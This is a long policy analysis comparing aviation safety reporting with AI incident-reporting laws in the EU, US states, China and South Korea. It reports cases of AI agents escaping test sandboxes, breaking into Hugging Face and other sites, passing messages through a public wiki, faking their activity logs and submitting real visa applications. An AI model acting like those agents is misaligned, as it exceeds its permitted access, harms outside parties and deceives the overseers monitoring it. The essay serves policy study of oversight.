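| Rules and procedures | 3 | Already passed |
| People noticing the danger and acting | 2 | Already passed |
| Warning systems | 3 | Already passed |
| Late recovery | 1 | Stopped the accident |
| Protections, including luck | 1 | Assumed to remain |
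| Low-energy event | 1 | Does not apply |

The total is 2, which converts to a barrier score of 1. This makes the event an X1, in the red band for the highest risks. When many events are added together, an X1 counts as 100,000, a tenth of the value of an actual crash on that scale.

Suppose instead that a cockpit alarm had made the pilots climb. The total would be 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 and the event would be an X3, which is yellow and worth 1,000. But if the assessor believed that luck could not have helped, the total would drop to 4 and the event would be an X2, which is red and worth 10,000. Because one small judgement can change an event's value tenfold, the method is better for deciding which reports to read first than for comparing countries' totals.

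Even so, an event in which nobody was hurt ranks near the top. A threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, as in American state law, would exclude it.

### Why American pilots report to NASA

The American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), launched a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA realised that its power to fine pilots and suspend their licences would discourage people from reporting. It therefore asked NASA, which researches aviation as well as space and cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976.

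Two analysts screen each report within five working days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The staff are mostly experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA date-stamps the strip at the top of the form, which has the reporter's name and address, and returns it without keeping a copy. It deletes anything else that could identify the people involved and eventually destroys the original report, leaving the reporter with the only proof of having filed it.

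Pilots may need that proof because the FAA offers a limited safe harbour, meaning a promise not to use a good-faith report fully against the person who made it. The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source and put it on record. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) hold:

- The violation was inadvertent.
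- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when he or she knew or should have known about it.

NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities without removing the names. The FAA is not allowed to use any of the other reports in enforcement, and it says that NASA has never breached confidentiality.

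In 50 years, ASRS has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued more than 8,150 alerts. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, or about one for every 250 reports. An alert goes to an organisation that can fix the problem, but NASA cannot order a fix. In 2023, for example, it alerted Los Angeles airport to confusing taxiway markings. The airport replied that the area met the standards, but said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge. Another alert that year led the FAA to correct a mismatch between two of its charts.

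### Honest mistakes and wilful violations

The EU regulation bases its protections on *just culture*, the principle that front-line staff should not be punished for actions, omissions or decisions consistent with their experience and training, but that gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts should not be tolerated.

The Paris controller's wrong digit looks like the kind of slip that the principle protects. A trained person said one number in place of another, and punishment would do little to stop the next person from doing the same. The principle does not cover what a Japan Airlines first officer did in October 2018. His blood alcohol was more than nine times the legal limit for a pilot when police arrested him at Heathrow shortly before a flight to Tokyo, and a court jailed him for ten months.

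Most hard cases involve carelessness, and the European Union doesn't allow punishment for ordinary carelessness. People lose protection if they commit wilful misconduct. They also lose it if they show a severe and manifest disregard of an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility, and cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety. In all other cases, employers may not penalise staff on the basis of what a reporter has told them, and disciplinary bodies may not use a report against the reporter or anyone it mentions.

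Governments must refrain from legal proceedings over an inadvertent violation that they know about only from a report, but national criminal law takes precedence over this rule, so prosecutors can still bring charges. A Dutch case from before the regulation shows why that worries pilots and controllers. In December 1998, controllers at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport cleared a Delta Air Lines jet for take-off while a vehicle was towing a Boeing 747 across the runway. The Delta crew saw it and stopped in time. Prosecutors took three controllers to court, and the case ended without punishment. Sidney Dekker, who studies human error, describes the case in his book *Just Culture* and writes that controllers' incident reports then fell by about half. If he is right, the prosecution deprived the Netherlands of a good deal of safety information.

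### From a finding to a binding order

Unlike reports and alerts, which only inform, an *airworthiness directive* is a legal order to inspect, repair or restrict a type of aircraft. An airline that has not done the work by the deadline may not fly the aircraft. Regulators normally consult the industry on a draft first, but in an emergency they skip that step and the order can take effect within hours.

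On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly pitched down, injuring several people. Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in one of the flight-control computers. It warned airlines on 28 November, and the same day EASA issued an emergency directive requiring them to fix affected aircraft before flying passengers in them again. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed the fix. For most, this meant returning to an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours.

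The event happened to an American airline, but the directive came from Europe because Airbus designs the A320 there. Under the rules of the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, the country responsible for an aircraft's design must send essential safety information to the countries where aircraft of that type are registered. EU members have given EASA this job. This makes sense because the manufacturer holds the drawings and test data and must report unsafe conditions to the authority that approved the design. Each country of registration then decides what to require for its own aircraft, and the FAA issued a matching directive for the A320. Countries can also act before the design authority does, as many did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019.

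AI has no equivalent of aviation's country of design. In July 2026, no treaty obliged the United States to tell other governments what it knew about OpenAI's agents.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

Flying has become far safer since the 1970s, but it is very hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reporting. The crash of TWA Flight 514 led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) and to an FAA requirement for ground-proximity alarms on airliners. Reporting and alarms could both have prevented the same kind of accident, and better training and air traffic radar came in over the same decades. NASA writes that prevented accidents are "unknowable", though it credits ASRS with considerable input into the 1981 rule that bars pilots from idle conversation at critical stages of flight.

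The EU's accident record is weak evidence on whether reporting improves safety. When the EU adopted its regulation in 2014, it noted that the rate of fatal accidents had stayed fairly constant for a decade, even though the 2003 directive had required governments to collect reports for most of that time. This suggests that collecting reports does not achieve much by itself, but it is a poor test of a system that also requires analyzing the reports and fixing the problems they reveal. Fatal accidents are also so rare that a modest improvement would be hard to see.

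The number of reports is no better as a measure. ASRS received about 400 a month in its earliest days and 8,841 a month in 2023, but nobody thinks flying became 22 times as dangerous. The reporters are also a skewed sample. In February 2026, 4,695 reports came from airline and air-taxi pilots and only 260 from mechanics. Pilots have a particular reason to report mistakes that put their licence at risk, because reporting can protect it. An aviation reference page, *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)*, warns that people often treat the data as statistically valid when it is not.

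Reporting is nearly complete for some kinds of aviation incident. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA, whereas most drug reactions go unreported. Bird strikes are an easy case because they often leave a mark and pilots have no reason to be ashamed of them, but a pilot who misreads a chart may leave no trace.

The best evidence that reporting helps therefore comes from individual fixes. Reports led directly to two improvements, the repainted markings in Los Angeles and the corrected chart, though nobody can say whether either prevented a crash.

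### Would aviation's methods suit AI?

Several years ago, the founders of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, modelled it on aviation's databases, hoping that developers would learn from one another's mistakes. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined all 962 incidents it held in March 2025 and accept that it has fallen short of that aim, because news stories rarely explain what went wrong technically. In 2023, its editors began looking for official responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents since then have received one.

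Richards and colleagues point out that, unlike aviation incidents, AI incidents come from many industries and most have no official investigators. The database includes a security robot that drove homeless people away and a helpline chatbot that gave dieting advice to people with eating disorders. A lesson from one is unlikely to help the makers of the other, since they share neither equipment nor procedures. By contrast, two airlines approaching Dulles fly the same route under the same rules, often in the same type of aircraft.

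The lack of investigators may matter more. Richards and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which Macrae identified 24 sources of risk from the first crash in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian. His study could be this detailed because transport regulators had investigated the crash and published their findings. So people can learn a great deal from an AI failure when it happens in an industry that already investigates accidents.

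Frontier developers resemble airlines more than AI companies in general do, because there are only a handful of them and they build similar models and run similar tests. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have had models break into outside companies' systems during hacking tests. Any developer preparing such a test would have benefited from a warning that agents under test may look for a way onto the internet.

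OpenAI's timeline also resembles the one at Dulles. In late May 2026, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, an OpenAI team saw an agent reach the internet against the rules. Under an aviation-style law, the staff who saw it would have had 72 hours to report it, even though it had harmed no one. If OpenAI's analysis had then found a safety risk, the company would have had to give a regulator its preliminary results and planned fixes by late June, at least 11 days before the break-in began. OpenAI might still have let the test continue, as it did even after its own responders had found the agents' messages, but someone outside the company would have had grounds to ask why.

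Such a law would need its own list of reportable events, and a first version would not be hard to write. It could include a model reaching a network it has no permission to use, agents exchanging messages through an unapproved channel, and a model interfering with its own monitoring. Staff can observe all of these without deciding whether the model is dangerous. Finding enough people to read the reports would be harder. NASA's analysts had more than 600 years of combined aviation experience by 2023, but hardly anyone has worked with AI agents for long.

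Other features of aviation would not transfer so easily. ASRS can hide a reporter among thousands of crews, but a detailed account of an unusual test at one of five or six AI companies might identify the company, and perhaps the team, even without names. The FAA can also offer pilots something valuable in return for reporting, because it controls their licences. AI engineers have no such licence and more reason to fear their employer or a lawsuit, so a safe harbour for them would have to protect against both.

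An equivalent of the emergency directive would work well for models that run only on their developer's servers, but hardly at all for models that anyone can download. A developer can return its own servers to an earlier version all at once, perhaps faster than airlines repaired the A320. Regulators can enforce a directive on aircraft because each one has a registration number and an owner, and someone must sign off the repair. Downloaded copies of a model are not registered, and the developer does not know most of the people who run them.

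## What must be reported about AI models, to whom and how fast

European aviation law lists events that people must report even when nobody gets hurt. The EU's AI Act and the laws of California, New York and Illinois each define an event that AI developers must report, but in most cases only after someone has suffered damage. In October 2026 the White House demanded much wider disclosure, but no federal statute clearly backs the demand.

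### Serious incidents in the EU

The AI Act's term for a reportable event is a *serious incident*. Under Article 3(49), this is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly" leads to one of four outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
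- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" broadens this definition. If a chatbot recommends the wrong dose of a drug and a patient dies because a doctor followed the recommendation, the chatbot has indirectly led to the death. But one of the four outcomes has to happen, so even an alarming near miss is not a serious incident.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, to track, document and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Developers must report incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

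The Act does not define "undue delay" in days. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025, sets specific deadlines. Companies can sign the Code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. A company that doesn't sign still has the same legal duty, but must show the AI Office in some other way that it complies.

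Under the Code, the deadline for a first report depends on the harm, and runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model
- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights

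The company must report once there is a reasonable likelihood that its model caused the harm, even if it has no proof. The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model, the evidence of the model's role, the company's response, and anything the company thinks the authorities should do.

Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model helped to shut down a regional power grid. The first report is due by 3 March. If the problem is still unresolved, an update is due within four weeks of that report. If the company resolves it on 1 April, the final report is due by 31 May, 60 days later. That report must analyze the root cause, including the inputs the model received and any safeguards that failed. It must also describe related patterns that the company noticed in its monitoring, which may include data on near misses. Under the Code's incident rules,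 the AI Office therefore learns of near misses only through reports on more serious incidents.

The five-day category has the weakest legal basis, because a cybersecurity breach is not one of the four outcomes in Article 3(49). Fischer and Presta (2026) point out in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission has included such breaches among serious incidents, but that its guidance is not binding. A company facing a fine could argue that the Act never required the report. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

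It is also unsettled how far the duty covers unreleased models. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, but the Commission's guidelines apply a developer's duties to the model's whole life, starting with its main training run. The two are hard to reconcile when an unreleased prototype causes damage during a test.

Article 73 creates a separate duty for makers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or helps to run a water supply. They have at most 15 days to report to the national authority where the incident happened, or 10 if someone dies and 2 if critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted. Until they tell the authority, they may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the cause. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must notify the Commission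 immediately.

This second duty was due to start in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 in most cases, and until 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Until then, Article 73 has little to apply to. Afterwards, one event could trigger both duties. If a hiring tool built on a frontier model discriminated against thousands of applicants, the tool's maker would report to a national authority and the model's developer would report to the AI Office.

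### Four kinds of incident in three American states

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, was the model for the other two state laws. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations, ten times the EU's figure. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same definition of a *critical safety incident*, which covers four kinds of event:

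1. Someone gets unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out that behaviour.

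"Catastrophic risk" means a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars in damage, from a single incident. In that incident, the model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade human control, or carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The definition excludes falls in share prices and harm from information that people could have found elsewhere in much the same form.

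Under the first item, a developer would not have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied the weights of the best model in the world unless somebody got hurt. California's lawmakers evidently considered a wider version, because the whistleblower part of the same bill has one that also covers damage to property. Only the fourth kind of incident requires no victim, and it comes with several conditions that are hard to judge.

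| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
| Normal deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |

In December 2026, only California's law is in force. New York's start date comes from the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and Illinois's comes from another firm, Wilson Sonsini. Illinois's rules on safety frameworks and independent audits apply a year after its law starts, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

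New York's deadline is also stricter than California's in what starts the clock. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident, a term the law does not define. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the 72 hours start when the company concludes that an incident has occurred or learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. If engineers have those facts on Monday morning, the report is due by Thursday morning, even if the company's lawyers don't reach a conclusion until Friday.

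All three states require incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury to be reported within 24 hours. In California and New York, these reports go to whichever authority is appropriate for the danger, such as the police. The office that collects AI reports may therefore learn of the most urgent cases later than the police do.

The reports can be as short as a paragraph. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. New York requires the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Developers in California may file an amended report if they learn more, but don't have to, whereas signatories of the EU Code must keep updating theirs.

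California's office must review the reports it gets from developers, and may review those from the public. It may pass reports to the governor, the legislature or the federal government. From 2027 it will publish an anonymised summary every year. But SB 53 does not require the office to warn anyone or give it the power to order a fix, so California's system has the reporting and assessment steps described for older industries but lacks the alert and action steps.

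The states do get some information before anything goes wrong. In California, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must send the emergency office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses. Illinois will also require regular summaries, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). These summaries are the closest these laws come to hazard reporting, but they depend on the company having assessed the risk. Arnold and Llerena warn that if the law makes companies report their assessments without setting a minimum standard for them, companies have a reason to skip assessments or do them less thoroughly.

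Penalties are small. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, or at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to face the penalty. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the bill's penalty section doesn't mention them. In New York the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

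California and New York both allow for a federal system to take over. If the federal government adopts reporting rules at least as strict as California's, the state's emergency office can recognise them. A developer could then choose to follow the federal rules, even if they involve no report to California.

### The visa applications and the White House's demand

On 8 October 2026, Anthropic told the US State Department that one of its models had submitted visa applications. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form during a test. When the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the department's website and submitted it (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). It filed one application in May and 19 in August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*).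 The department processed none of them, and a department official said its systems were never compromised. However, the government did not learn of the first application until about five months after it was filed.

The next day Anthropic published an account of this and several other incidents. In response, Hoefer reports, the White House's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told developers to disclose any incident involving their models immediately and to repair the harm promptly. It described this as a national security obligation, not a voluntary step.

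Aydogan notes that the statement gave no enforcement mechanism or penalties. It also said "immediately" without setting a deadline in hours. On 30 November, Fischer and Presta wrote that there was still no federal law clearly requiring companies to report when their models break out of a test. A company that kept quiet would apparently be breaking a White House instruction but no law. But developers that sell to the federal government have good reason to comply, because doing so helps them stay on friendly terms with it.

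A few days later, according to Hoefer, the task force held its first formal meeting and asked Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a way for AI companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents. Choosing a defence official suggests that the government sees these reports mainly as a security matter. A process run from the Pentagon might handle secrets well but be less effective at warning a hospital or a foreign government.

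The most careful federal text so far is the voluntary *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST (the government's standards institute), the NSA (its electronic intelligence agency) and CISA (its civilian cybersecurity agency) published on 16 October 2026. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits its operator set on the task or on human oversight. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The visa applications easily fit this definition, though they hurt nobody.

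The agencies define a control incident as one in which the AI system is the source of the problem, and a cybersecurity incident as one in which a system or information is the target. The Hugging Face breach was both, but an unauthorised payment by an agent might be only a control incident. If an attacker tricks an agent by hiding instructions in a web page, the agencies treat the agent's actions as instructed, so they don't class this as primarily a control incident.

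They also define a control near miss as an event that did not become an incident but created a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. According to Hoefer, the document sets up channels through which companies can share both incidents and near misses with the three agencies. It also recommends a way for affected outsiders to report to the developer, which would have helped Hugging Face, and severity criteria that each company sets before an incident occurs. The agencies leave a common severity scale for future work, so for now each company decides which uninstructed actions are "significant".

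If these definitions became law, American developers would have to report far more than under any state law. But *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) describes the document as voluntary, and as the government's most detailed guidance on securing AI tests.

General cybersecurity law does not fill the gap either. A law Congress passed in 2022 will require critical infrastructure companies to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. In July 2026 the government expected to finish the detailed rule by September (SC Media, *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September*, 2026), but in November the rule was still awaiting White House review (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026). Even once the rule applies,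 the duty to report will fall on the company that suffers an attack, and the developer whose model carried out the attack would not have to report unless its own operations were covered and affected.

### China and South Korea

China has the shortest deadlines of any of these governments, but its rules concern illegal content and damaged networks more than dangerous model behaviour. Under its 2023 interim measures on generative AI, a company that offers an AI service to the public and finds illegal content, which in China includes much political speech, must promptly stop the content, correct the model (for example by further training) and report to the authorities. The measures do not apply to models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public.

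A second set of Chinese rules, in force since November 2025, covers network security incidents. China sorts these into four levels and sets reporting deadlines for all but the lowest. A leak of more than a million people's personal information, for example, would be subject to a deadline. Operators of critical infrastructure have one hour to report, and most other network operators have four. They must submit a full account within 30 days of dealing with the incident. Officials may reduce or waive punishment for an operator that had reasonable protections and reported as required, which is a limited safe harbour.

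A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would probably have had to report within hours if the damage was serious enough, but one in OpenAI's position might not have had to report anything until its own network was harmed.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of models above a computing threshold to assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and to run a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents. They must submit the results to the science ministry. The ministry therefore learns how a company manages incidents, but the Act does not set a deadline for reporting each one. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and the government has promised a grace period of at least a year before it imposes any.

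### What developers have promised

Where the law doesn't require disclosure, companies decide what to disclose, to whom and when. Fischer and Presta describe two examples of poor disclosure. After discovering that one of its agents had breached Australia's Medicare statistics portal, OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government, and did so by emailing a general public inbox. Google took nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only when the *Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

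OpenAI apologised to Australia and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings before its internal investigation finished. The EU Code's staged reports follow the same principle. Separately, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia have signed a White House accord that commits them to four layers of controls and audits.

California's law can make some of a developer's promises legally binding. It requires each large developer to publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. A developer that breaks its framework faces the same penalty of up to $1 million as one that fails to report. A promise to tell governments within two days would be enforceable if it appeared in the framework, but much harder to enforce if it appeared only in a blog post. The penalty also gives cautious developers a reason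 to keep their frameworks vague.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, announced that all its members had also signed an agreement to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier models. This could let developers warn competitors before they make the same mistake, which the airline that narrowly avoided the mountain near Dulles could not do. But the sharing is confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well it works. The agreement was more than a year old when models from several of the big developers broke out of their tests in the same summer.

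### The rules side by side

| Rule | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Near misses | Internal use | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, most capable models | Serious incident | AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | Only as background to an incident | Unsettled before release | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Serious incident | National authority | 2 to 15 days | No | Not before the system is in use or on sale | Set by each country |
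| California | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only some deception by a model | Covered, plus regular risk summaries | $1 million per violation |
| New York and Illinois (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | State offices | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are at risk | Only some deception by a model | Covered, plus regular risk summaries | In New York, $1 million, then $3 million |
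| White House statement | Incidents involving a company's models | Process being designed | "Immediately" | Voluntary channels | Covered | None stated |
| China, network incidents | Serious harm to networks or data | Cyberspace and other authorities | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | No | Only if a network or data suffers | Fines under cybersecurity law |
| South Korea | No trigger for single incidents | Science ministry | None for single incidents | No | Covered by risk management duties | 30 million won |

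### Why lawmakers set the thresholds high

One reason lawmakers require so few reports is that reporting takes work. SB 53's opening findings mention the need to avoid burdening smaller companies, and during an incident the people who could write a report are often the ones trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest requiring only a simple notice at first and the details later, with periodic reports for less urgent events. That seems right, and a report that fits into a paragraph takes little work anyway. Deciding whether an event qualifies may take longer than writing it up. Lawyers could argue for days over whether a model used "deceptive techniques", but engineers can usually tell fairly quickly whether it accessed a network without permission.

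Lawmakers also worry that trivial reports would bury the serious ones. Johnson writes that many researchers at frontier AI companies think hundreds or even thousands of escapes from test environments may have happened over the summer of 2026. But a thousand escapes in three months would be about 11 a day, far fewer than the 300-plus daily reports that NASA's aviation system received in February 2026. Finding qualified people to read the reports is harder than handling that volume, since a state emergency office may have nobody who has investigated an AI agent.

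Drug regulators manage the volume of reports by asking for the most serious ones quickly and many of the rest periodically. An AI law could do the same, with a high threshold for urgent reports and a low one for a monthly list. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that short reports should cover a wide range of events and that lawmakers should reserve narrow categories for more demanding disclosures.

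Secrecy is the hardest of these concerns to answer. A good account of how a model escaped also shows how to get past the same defences, and an office that held such accounts from every developer would be an obvious target for spies. Hoefer points out that companies also have reason to fear that a candid report would help anyone who sues them.

California exempts these reports from its public records law and, for those on internal use, limits access to officials with a specific need to know. Such protections can go too far. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that restrict officials from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI, because the federal government may need that information and a state agency may be unable to act on it. A high reporting threshold also protects secrets poorly, since the details of a model's escape are just as sensitive when somebody has died.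 Limiting what the first report contains would be better. A developer can tell a regulator that a model reached the internet during a test without describing the flaw it used, then supply the technical details later through a secure channel.

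## Where AI reporting thresholds miss

On 10 August 2026, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told state lawmakers that the Hugging Face breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

### The breach under state law

Nobody died or was injured, so the breach could qualify as a critical safety incident only under the category for models that deceive their developers. In July, Arnold and Llerena checked the breach against each element of that category's definition (deception, the exception for tests, and a materially higher catastrophic risk) and found room for doubt about all three.

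The agents got past OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. This looks like deception, but they may only have used every available means of solving the task, without hiding anything. In July, outsiders could not tell which it was. Later in August, after Snow had spoken, METR provided part of the answer when it reported that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, which is a very clear way to deceive whoever is monitoring them.

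Sources disagree about the exception for tests. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* treats the law as expressly excluding the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena think the exception probably doesn't apply, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking on set problems in a closed environment. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers tests designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer rather than hacking.

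Catastrophic risk is the hardest element to satisfy. An AI model that can hack without help is more dangerous than one that can't, but most improvements in capability make a model more dangerous in some way. The breach did limited financial damage, far short of 50 deaths or a billion dollars. A lawyer for the state could answer that the law's definition of catastrophic risk specifically includes cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, and that OpenAI's agents carried one out. The two sides would then be disputing how much closer this breach brought the world to a much larger one, which nobody can measure.

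Arnold and Llerena's main objection is that the law requires a developer to report only if a model deceived someone and the risk has grown, but officials need the report to work out whether either is true.

California's attorney general opened an investigation after the breach and sued OpenAI on 16 November, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state's own emergency office did not consider the event reportable. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

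### The breach under EU law

The EU's definition has no deception test, but it requires one of four kinds of harm. The breach most plausibly counts as serious harm to property, since the agents took credentials, internal data and private code, and Hugging Face had to repair its systems. The breach also fits the Code of Practice's cybersecurity category, but that category has a weaker legal basis.

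*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the breach was reportable, but that future incidents may not be. The main argument against a duty to report is that Article 2(8) exempts work done before a model goes on the market. OpenAI was running a test, and a prototype it never meant to release did most of the damage. If the exemption applies, OpenAI had no duty to report, however much harm the agents did.

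There are several replies:

- OpenAI's first account named two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. If Sol was already on the market, the exemption did not cover it.
- The exemption is for testing, and breaking into Hugging Face was no part of the test.
- The Commission's guidelines apply a developer's duties from the start of a model's main training run.

The Act also says that the exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but this is of limited help because the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory, and nobody intended these agents to leave the laboratory.

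The reply about Sol is the strongest, but it depends on the coincidence that the prototype wasn't running alone. If it had been, it could have done the same damage to the same victim, and OpenAI would have had a much better case for saying nothing. The exemption makes sense for experiments that stay in the laboratory, since a regulator has little reason to supervise every failed training run, but it makes much less sense once a model has harmed an outsider.

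The AI Office seems to think it has some authority here. It found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies requests for information about their models' break-ins, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), summarising Euronews. Legal experts still dispute whether the EU AI Act applies.

### The German wiki

The public first learned that OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki to pass messages when Reuters reported it on 4 September. OpenAI officials had known for weeks but had not disclosed it, according to Seetharaman and Satter in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. The company confirmed the story the next day (CTech). Within days, outside researchers had found 12 more websites that the agents had reached, according to Fortune (2026).

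Nobody was hurt in the incident. Mission Local reports that SB 53 did not cover it, and Hennis (2026) argues in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line* that it also fell below the EU's threshold. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission anyway. Filing carries little legal risk for a company because the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

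OpenAI made a different choice about the RubyGems incident, named after a public library of code for the Ruby programming language. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Euractiv adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an event must be before it has to be reported. Until this is clarified, the developer in effect decides what to report.

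A duty to report the wiki might not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because OpenAI's officials probably learned of the wiki only after the breach. But a report in August would have given other developers a reason to check whether their own agents were leaving messages on public websites.

### Ten incidents, eight criteria

The breach and the wiki are two cases from one company. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tested their own escalation criteria on ten very different incidents. They developed the criteria from 27 candidates found in AI rules and in older fields such as public health and finance. They left out some obvious ones, including whether anyone intended the harm, because assessors can rarely tell at the start and intent doesn't change whether countries need to cooperate.

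| Criterion | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|
| 1. Cause | Did AI help to cause the incident, and how sure is that? |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this area, as many exclude military use? |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did a model help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did its weights leak, or did its developer lose control? |
| 4. Pattern | Do earlier incidents share the same root cause? |
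| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and did it reach level 4 (severe) or 5 (catastrophic)? |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to cooperate? |
| 7. Irreversibility | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? |
| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that others share? |

The assessor works down the list and reaches one of three outcomes. *Escalate* means that countries need to coordinate a response. The assessor escalates an incident if it meets criterion 3, or if it combines severe harm with spread across borders. *Alert* means that other countries should receive information or help, usually because of a near miss or a cross-border problem that isn't yet severe. *Discard* means that no international response is needed. The assessor immediately discards an incident that fails either of the first two criteria.

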